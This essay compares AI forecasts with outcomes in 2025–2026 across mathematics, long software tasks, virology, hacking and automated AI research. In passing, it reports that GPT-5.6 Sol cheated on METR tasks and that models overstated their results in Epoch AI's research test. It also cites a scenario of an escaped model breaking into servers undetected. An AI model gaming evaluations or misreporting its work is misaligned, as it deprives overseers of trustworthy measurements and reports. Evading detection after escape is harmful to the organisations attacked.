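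Cotra had also forecast an Epoch Capabilities Index of 169. She calculated that this corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, but guessed that the real score would be nearer 80% because progress slows as scores approach the maximum. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% in June, though on the corrected problems. Both mathematics and software therefore moved faster than she expected in 2026, and the surprise in software came first.

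### The bet of 2022

The AI Digest survey left out physical skills. A bet that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered in April 2022 included two of them. They were replying to a forum post that gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by a deadline. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

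They found two takers. They and a forum user called Tomás B. each staked $500 on the January 1, 2026 deadline. They also staked $500 against Nathan Helm-Burger's $1,500 on the January 1, 2030 deadline. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

Critics pointed out that these odds did not contradict the original post. The milestones fell far short of dangerous AI, so someone could consider at least two of them likely and still think the post alarmist. If the seven milestones were independent and equally likely, a 23% chance for each would make the 2026 bet fair, and a 34% chance would make the 2030 bet fair, so Barnett and Besiroglu could have offered the bet while giving AI a decent chance at every item on their list.

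| Milestone | Met by January 1, 2026? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Yes | The best score reached 94.8% before 2025 |
| IMO gold medal | Yes | The 2025 results met Christiano's conditions, which the bet adopted |
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Unclear | A high average can hide a low score in one of the 57 subjects |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Unclear | Only a model's first answer counts, and it must pass every test |
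| A training run of over 10^30 calculations, or on $1 billion of computing hardware | Unclear | The answer depends on an estimate of a single run's cost |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes | Probably not | It must have an error rate below 1% and work at close to human speed |
| Tesla cars that make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Probably not | Tesla would have to publish figures that include mistakes a human driver prevented |

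By July 2025, the two mathematics milestones were enough to decide the 2026 bet, regardless of the other five. Barnett had already conceded in March 2023, although he did not think he had lost yet, and Besiroglu had conceded that December.

In 2022 Barnett did not expect these skills to arrive so far apart. He told a critic that he would be "genuinely baffled" if AGI were close while the world still lacked good self-driving cars, dishwashing robots and AI that could do mathematics word problems. The critic expected AI to master word problems before AGI arrived, but was less sure about the robots and cars, thinking it more likely than not that they would come first too. The writer of the original post argued that AGI could arrive without the robots and cars because driving and handling objects require an excellent model of the visual world and precise control of movement, which have little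 to do with symbolic reasoning. That writer considered MMLU and APPS the most likely milestones and knew little about the mathematics contests, but was apparently right that the physical tasks would take longer.

Barnett later reviewed his choices and was shocked at how weak his reasoning had been. He had not noticed that random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, or that incorrect programs could pass the tests in APPS. The computing power used for training had been doubling every six months, and he would lose on the training-compute milestone if that trend continued. He also suspected that Christiano had exaggerated the difficulty of an IMO gold.

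The dishwashing robot was the only item on which he still thought he and Besiroglu were fundamentally right. He was less sure about Tesla. He had meant to require human-level driving, but most people drive far more than 100,000 miles in their lives, so he decided that bar was too low. Even so, it seems to have gone unmet until 2026.

The bet is weak evidence about how much each skill surprised its authors, because they bet on the whole list and gave no probability for any one item. The physical milestones also require much more documentation. A single published score can settle the MATH item, but a video of a robot stacking plates would not be enough without the robot's failure rate and speed. A company could build a good dishwashing robot and never publish those figures.

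### Surveys of AI researchers

Many of these forecasters came from the same small community. Cotra and the staff of the AI Futures Project took part in the AI Digest survey, which Eli Lifland helped run. Barnett and Besiroglu made their bet on a forum popular with people worried about AI. They read one another's arguments, so their errors are probably related.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a larger and more varied group, researchers who publish on AI, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the researchers' median date in 2016 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks was 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the date for high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved about one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and 13 years earlier between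 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey was also much larger, with 1,714 answers to this question, compared with 461 in 2022 and 259 in 2016.

The 2047 forecast is for machines that outperform people at every task, so it depends on the last and hardest task, whether that is surgery, plumbing or research. A researcher could have expected AI to prove famous theorems in 2026 and still have answered 2047 because they expected plumbing to take that long. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore does not show that the 2047 date was wrong. We also can't tell from the 13-year shift in the forecast whether mathematics caused it.

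The wording of Grace and colleagues' question affected the forecasts more than the year they asked it. When they asked about the full automation of labor instead of high-level machine intelligence, the median date moved by more than 69 years. The two ideas sound alike, so researchers who took both seriously would presumably have given much closer dates. This sensitivity to wording makes the forecasts a poor baseline for measuring surprise.

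The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel allows a more direct comparison because its members have forecast scores in both mathematics and programming. Fewer than a quarter expected AI to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and AI came close in June 2026. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from results published soon after the survey closed that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

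In 2025, the panel's experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it only 30%. If the chance was the same every year, the first group's forecast implies about a 10% chance of a solution within a year, and the second group's about 2%. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about a year later, so it would be a surprise of roughly 3 bits to the first group and more than 5 bits to the second. The median forecast of 14% on a programming benchmark can't be converted into bits without knowing how uncertain the experts were. These figures therefore show that the panel underestimated both skills, but not which one it underestimated more.

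## How did forecasts of agentic and dangerous skills turn out?

In 2026 AI finished longer software tasks than most forecasters had expected, although the boldest forecasts for 2025 had overestimated progress. AI also matched expert virologists on a written test about five years before experts thought it would. Few people published dated forecasts about hacking, and forecasts of automated AI research have been too high in some cases and too low in others. The evidence is mostly weaker than in mathematics, where a medal score or a checked proof can show whether a forecast was right.

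### How METR measures long tasks

The usual measure of agentic skill is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the human time rises. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures difficulty in human hours, and the AI usually needs much less time.

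The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the success curve crosses 80%, and it is far shorter than the 50% horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizons in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A forecast that omits the success rate could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

### The forecasts for 2025 were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and then surpass people at everything. A commenter replying to tdo read one of the project's curves as forecasting a horizon of about 4 hours at 80% success for the end of 2025. He doubted that any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon. In April 2026, the record was still 1.5 hours.

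ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described another fast path that AI did not take. He had found some of the arguments for very rapid progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon at 50% success by August. GPT-5 managed less than a third of that. He calculated that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024, so progress had sped up, but by much less than the fast path required. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than on that path.

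### Cotra's 24 hours

In a January post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast that the record AI time horizon at 50% success would rise from just under five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because the horizon might have begun to double faster.

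In February, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so the horizon had to double only once more in ten months to reach Cotra's median forecast. Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast on March 5, seven weeks after making it, calling it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would have been barely above the previous record. Cotra had other reasons for changing her mind. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect.

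Her new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She argued on Planned Obsolescence that very long software projects are often collections of shorter tasks, so a team can split up a month-long project even though it couldn't usefully split an hour of debugging. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore keep making progress on a project of any size, with some AIs dividing up the work and others doing it. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

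METR published new measurements on November 20, using a task set that included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If the success rate is 50%, the horizon is about 40 hours, which was Cotra's 80th percentile in January. With a few weeks of the year left, that is between her two medians.

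Her first forecast was therefore slightly too low. At that pace, the horizon grows from 24 to 40 hours in less than three months. Early in the year, traders on Manifold expected a doubling time of 3.5 to 4 months, which seems to have been about right.

### The expert panel's forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the 80% horizon in a survey from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It told participants that the record was 1.5 hours and asked them to forecast the longest horizon by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

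On May 8 METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The horizon had therefore reached the public's median forecast before the survey closed, and was less than half an hour short of the other two medians. The three medians implied that the horizon would take roughly seven or eight months to double, but a model had already doubled it.

This was partly bad luck, like the Hypermind forecast that Google's Minerva model proved wrong on the day it came due. But the Forecasting Research Institute also asked a question that depends less on one week's news: when would AI reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more? The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is already about seven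 hours, so the experts' date looks at least three years too late.

| Forecast | Success rate | Predicted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's fast path, August 2025 | 50% | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| *AI 2027* curve, end of 2025 | 80% | 4 hours | 1.5 hours in April 2026 |
| Cotra, end of 2026 | 50% | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |
| Expert panel, end of 2026 | 80% | 3.4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May |

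### How far can anyone trust these numbers?

The outcomes in the table are much less certain than exam scores. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used until the autumn. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

Cheating made the problem worse when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the result depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). R&D World reports that leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is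 about 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the recent pace. Depending on the scoring rule, Cotra's 24 hours would have been far too high or far too low.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to account for failed human attempts and tasks no person had finished. A plausible systematic error could lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so forecasts of how fast horizons grow are easier to score than forecasts of a particular horizon length.

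However, equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. An AI can go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Someone who extended the early trend would have had good reason to expect a slowdown, but the trend did not slow.

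### Benchmark tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's older tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon on real work at OpenAI was therefore probably around three hours, while METR's tasks suggested about 40 hours. The completion rate had been 23% in March, so the agents were also improving quickly at real work.

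Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is even larger at 80% success. He estimated from general capability scores that the best model in September would have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. His estimates for real work inside OpenAI and Google were about 12 and 9 minutes, or 133 and 177 times shorter. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict.

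Naam's 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and it is almost four times the seven hours suggested by GPT-5's ratio. He also considers the objection that some requests inside a company may be impossible. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would look very short however capable it was. These problems probably account for some of the gap. But Epoch AI also found a gap when it gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

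AI therefore became able to complete long software tasks with clear goals later than in the boldest forecasts of 2025 but earlier than in most forecasts of 2026. The direction of those errors is fairly certain, but their size is not. Nobody in the table forecast how well AI would do ordinary office work, so its weaker results on that work don't count against the forecasters.

### Biology

The most striking error outside mathematics may be a forecast about virology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. One question was when AI would match a top team of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory work. The median date in both groups was 2030 or later.

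The nonprofit SecureBio, which helped create the test, was already trying it on AI models but published its results in April 2025, after the participants had made their forecasts. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. The institute then worked with SecureBio to compare o3 with a top team, and concluded that AI had probably reached the milestone by that April.

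The forecast was therefore about five years too late. If the chance of arrival was the same every month, a median date five years away implies about a 7% chance of arrival in the first six months, which corresponds to about 4 bits of surprise. That is more surprising than olympiad gold was to the experts in the 2022 tournament, but less surprising than the Riemann hypothesis.

The participants cared about the date because they thought it affected the risk of a disaster. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. They had expected that higher risk to come in the next decade.

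It is much less clear whether AI had become as dangerous as the test scores suggest. The test evaluates written answers, and a person who gets a good answer still has to do the laboratory work. The same question came up when the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*. It judged AI's bioweapon capabilities to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their risk levels. A reader objected that the companies had done so as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" the need for its stricter level, and OpenAI had said it expected coming models to reach its own stricter level.

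The reader added that most studies looked at how much AI helps beginners. A beginner could improve a great deal and still be unable to do any harm. There was less evidence that AI helps people with practical laboratory work or helps experts past the hardest steps. The AI Digest respondents had given a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating, and when OpenAI later did so, it also based the decision on help for beginners.

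AI became skilled at answering virology questions earlier than forecast, and the evidence for this is good because the test existed before the result and people took it too. It is still unclear whether the practical danger has arrived early, on time or not at all.

### Cyberattack

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range. On December 1 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that these two OpenAI models had compromised a much harder network.

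| | April 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Small and weakly defended | The institute's hardest, with strengthened security |
| Models that succeeded | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |

Both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from June, had never succeeded. But the conditions favored the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. The result doesn't show that they could do the same to a company whose security staff were watching.

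Progress on a narrower test was just as fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement.

It is hard to say how early this was, because few forecasters gave a date for anything similar. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated the 2025 Cybench score by 20 points, but that benchmark consists of separate competition tasks, not whole networks.

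*AI 2027* came closer to forecasting this skill. Its entry for January 2027 describes an unreleased model that could, if it escaped, plan and carry out break-ins at other organizations' servers without being caught. The institute's result came a month earlier, and OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra. But avoiding detection is a large part of the scenario, and a range with no active defenders doesn't test it. The scenario's timing was probably about right, and may have been slightly late.

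AI therefore became skilled at attacking networks earlier than the survey respondents expected and at about the time given in the scenario. The results are good evidence of what the models could do under the stated conditions, but one survey question and one scenario entry are too little to establish how well people foresaw AI's progress in hacking.

### Automated AI research: the forecasts for 2025

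AI that can do AI research could speed up progress in every other skill, including dangerous ones. *AI 2027* depicts this happening during 2027, and its authors have since checked several times whether real progress is keeping pace with the scenario.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress on its quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Software skill was among the areas that fell short. According to another comment under tdo's post, the scenario implied a score of 85% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. The best score had reached only 80.9% by the end of the year. AI companies' revenue, however, grew faster than predicted.

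One of the forecasters' worst misses was uplift, or how much AI speeds up people's work. One of them explained that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025 because METR had not yet published a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. Their later estimate for the end of the year was about what they had originally assumed for its beginning. He thought this arguably made the grade too harsh, because uplift had grown a good deal during the year, though from a lower level than they had believed.

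The AI Futures Project's own dates moved back and forth. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An AI company with such a system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. By April he had moved the date to mid-2028. According to the AI Futures Project, he did so partly because of new measurements and partly because Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough to lower the 80% time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one. By August the group thought progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

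### The revision of November 2026

They changed their forecasts again in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as AI companies had in the past. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

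*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, or roughly 2 to the power 0.8. In their August forecasts, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive. If the estimate is right, the speed-up surprised him by more than 4.6 bits and the others by more. By the same measure, Anthropic was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

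In nine months, the group went from finding its scenario too fast to finding it too slow. The two results are compatible because the February grade covered many measures of public AI systems in 2025, while the November estimate covered one kind of progress at one company in late 2026. Either result alone would give a reader the wrong idea about the scenario's accuracy.

The group now forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it even odds of arriving before 2029. Several methods gave similar dates:

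| What Lifland and colleagues extrapolated | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's judgment about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated | Late 2027 |
| Their full model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is less reassuring because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. At the low end of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3 times with 80% due to AI would mean that AI contributed a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would be much less surprising.

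Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely agreed with METR's findings but became less comfortable with them. He thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed less to the speed-up, which may not be self-reinforcing. He also objects to using the report to draw conclusions about AI that surpasses experts in every field. Such AI might need data from outside AI research that takes a long time to collect, a possibility METR did not examine.

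### Can AI do the research?

Direct tests suggest more modest abilities than the November revision does. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

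METR found a similar weakness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills relevant to automating AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

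AI can still speed up research that people direct. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned researchers to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than staff's own estimates. But the pilot compares two AI models on a single task with an easily measured goal, so it doesn't show how much either model would speed up research as a whole.

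These results are compatible. A company could speed up progress by having AI run experiments and write code while people choose the ideas. That would be enough to match METR's estimate but fall well short of a superhuman AI researcher.

No milestone for fully automated AI research has been reached, so forecasts of when it will happen can be scored as early or late only if their deadlines have nearly passed. In January Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could dismiss its whole technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. This now looks very unlikely, since OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. If it doesn't happen, her surprisal will be only 0.15 bits.

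The unresolved forecasts disagree by decades. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about a lower bar, AI that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. Their median date was 2050, assuming that it happens this century. If AI reaches the higher bar before 2028, the experts' date will be more than 20 years too late. Otherwise, Lifland and colleagues will have lost some credibility, but the experts' median date will still be more than two decades away.

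## Does an early mathematics milestone show which skills arrive first?

An early mathematics milestone shows that AI reached it sooner than forecasters expected, not which skills arrive first, because forecasters may have been just as wrong about other skills. In 2025 and 2026, AI reached some mathematics milestones before milestones in hacking and biology and others after them, so the order depends on which milestones one compares. Whether skill at proof makes AI safer is a separate question, because proving a system safe also requires an accurate model of the world and a precise definition of harm.

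### Early is not the same as first

Suppose forecasters expect AI to prove a certain kind of theorem in 2035 and to break into a certain kind of network in 2027. Mathematics can come first only if its forecast error is more than eight years larger than hacking's. If AI proves the theorem in 2026 and breaks into the network in 2025, the errors are nine years and two years. The difference is only seven years, so hacking still comes first.

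The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was about nine years too late, and the experts' forecast for the virology test was about five years too late. Even so, AI probably matched the virologists 19 months before the Riemann proof.

An early mathematics milestone is still some evidence about which skills arrive first. Someone who hears that AI proved a famous theorem nine years earlier than forecast, and knows nothing about hacking milestones, should think it more likely than before that AI's mathematics is ahead of its hacking. She should change her mind less if the cause probably improved hacking too, as better reasoning models would. In practice, she can look up the hacking milestones instead of inferring the order.

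### The dates side by side

Most of these dates are when someone announced or measured a result, so the skill itself may be somewhat older.

| Date | Field | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Mathematics | Scored 94.8% on the MATH contest problems |
| April 2025 | Biology | Probably matched a top team of virologists on a written test |
| July 2025 | Mathematics | Reached a gold medal score at the IMO |
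| During 2025 | Biology | Led OpenAI to raise its rating for biological and similar risks to "high" |
| End of 2025 | Hacking | Scored 82% on the Cybench competition tasks |
| December 2025 | Long software tasks | Reached a 50% time horizon of nearly 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Long software tasks | Reached a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours |
| April 2026 | Hacking | Took over a small, weakly defended test network |
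| May 2026 | Mathematics | Disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture |
| August 2026 | Machine-checked proof | Finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |
| September 2026 | Mathematics | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem |
| October 2026 | Machine-checked proof | Proved security properties of 123 software libraries |
| November 2026 | Mathematics | Proved the Riemann hypothesis with Levent Alpöge |
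| November 2026 | Long software tasks | Reached a time horizon of about 40 hours |
| December 2026 | Hacking | Took over a much harder test network |

The order in which these skills arrived could be almost anything, depending on which milestone represents each one. If we use olympiad gold for mathematics and the small network for hacking, mathematics came first by nine months. If we use the Riemann hypothesis and the small network, hacking came first by seven months. If we use the Riemann hypothesis and the harder network, mathematics came first by 11 days. Biology came after the MATH score but before olympiad gold.

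There is no neutral way to choose, because nobody has a common scale for these skills. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on this problem, points out that scoring 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test doesn't make someone 50% better at mathematics than a person who scores 4. It is even harder to say which computer network is as difficult as an olympiad medal.

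The same model's ability can also vary widely between fields. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists did in their own specialties. Epoch AI measured o3's FrontierMath score at 18.7%, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put its 50% time horizon at around 110 minutes.

The relevant thresholds for deciding which skills arrive first are the skill needed to prove systems safe and the skill needed to cause severe harm. None of the milestones in the table clearly marks either. Severe harm may not require the best hackers. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues study what AI does for people with little skill in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a much lower threshold than taking over a hardened network. But they also write that realistic tests need defenders who can detect and counter an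 attack. The test networks in the table had no such defenders.

Skills may also arrive in a different order in AI that anyone can download than in the best AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. In mathematics, reviewers of the October First Proof round rated a system built on another open model, Kimi K3, below the leading model of December 2025, which suggests a gap of at least ten months. The models and types of test differ, but the results give some reason to think that downloadable AI is further behind in research mathematics than in hacking. If so, criminals could get useful hacking tools before independent safety researchers get a useful open prover.

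### Does automatic checking put mathematics ahead?

If automatic checking drives progress, mathematics should be ahead of skills whose results are slow or expensive to judge, such as laboratory work. But programs can also check much of the work in programming and hacking, so those skills should advance about as fast as mathematics.

Measured rates of progress mostly fit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from existing benchmarks in several fields, and two other groups have made similar measurements for hacking.

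| Skill | Time for the horizon to double | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | About 3 months | METR |
| Software | About 4 months | METR |
| Hacking | 4.7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | 5.7 months | Lyptus Research |
| Driving a Tesla | About 20 months | METR |

Hacking may have lagged behind software at first. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at roughly three hours on hacking tasks, while METR estimated it at about 12 hours on software. That fourfold gap is two doublings, or about 11 months at the pace Lyptus measured. Some of the gap may come from Lyptus's limit of two million tokens per task.

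The gap probably shrank soon afterwards. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above the earlier trend. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking horizon doubled every eight months. Three months later, it revised that figure to 4.7 months. By the spring, its narrow tasks were too easy to measure the limits of the newest models.

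Automatic checking does not explain the virology result, which came before most of the mathematics. A language model can learn a great deal about laboratory work from published text, and the test required written answers. Checking matters more when a model must work through many steps that nobody has written down. It may explain AI's ability to prove new theorems better than it explains AI's ability to answer biology questions.

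### Does one general ability drive every score?

If one underlying ability drives most of AI's skills, they should rise together, and a breakthrough in mathematics would be evidence of progress in hacking and biology too. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

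These figures exaggerate how closely the skills are linked. Among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones know more words, because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Similarly, a language model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, even if companies improved each skill separately. Epoch AI acknowledges this and notes that some of the correlations rest on very few models.

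In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for a more detailed pattern by finding the few weighted sums of benchmark scores that best account for the differences between models. One sum, in which every benchmark counted positively, accounted for about half of the variation. The next sum was only borderline significant, but it is more relevant to the order in which skills arrive. Models with high values on it did well on agentic tasks and badly on vision and FrontierMath's Tier 4. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

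The large part that the scores share may exist because a company can only raise one deep ability, which lifts every score. Or the skills may be separate, and companies may work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI took the Claude pattern as slight evidence for separate skills, since Anthropic had concentrated on agentic programming and its models were unexceptional at advanced mathematics.

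Anthropic's models later improved at mathematics. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the best scores on FrontierMath, and by November another Claude model had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Either explanation fits this improvement. An underlying ability may have improved enough for the hardest mathematics, or Anthropic may have decided to work on mathematics, as its employment of the number theorist Alpöge suggests. If companies partly choose the order in which skills arrive, the order so far is a poor guide to the next few years.

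*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, describes each model by four separate abilities. It groups FrontierMath with science questions and tests of hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, and puts long agentic tasks in a separate group. This suggests that models may not become good at mathematics without also gaining dangerous knowledge.

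It is also fragile, because the analysts had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark and needed extra assumptions to get a stable answer. They also found that every model since 2023 scored above all their human groups on the science and mathematics ability. But the best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath in late 2024, so this ability must mostly reflect how much a model knows rather than whether it can do research. The analysts put the best models at about the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks in the summer of 2026.

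METR's comparison of fields suggests that skills can improve at similar rates and still be far apart. In early 2025, contest mathematics, science questions and software had 50% horizons of roughly one to three hours. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they were growing about as fast. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was nearly two years behind.

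The mathematics figures in that comparison are rough. METR's researcher estimated how long contest questions take from the length of the exam and his own experience of taking it. Many of the horizons were also longer than the longest tasks in the benchmark. METR warns that people tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect AI to improve soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in these benchmarks.

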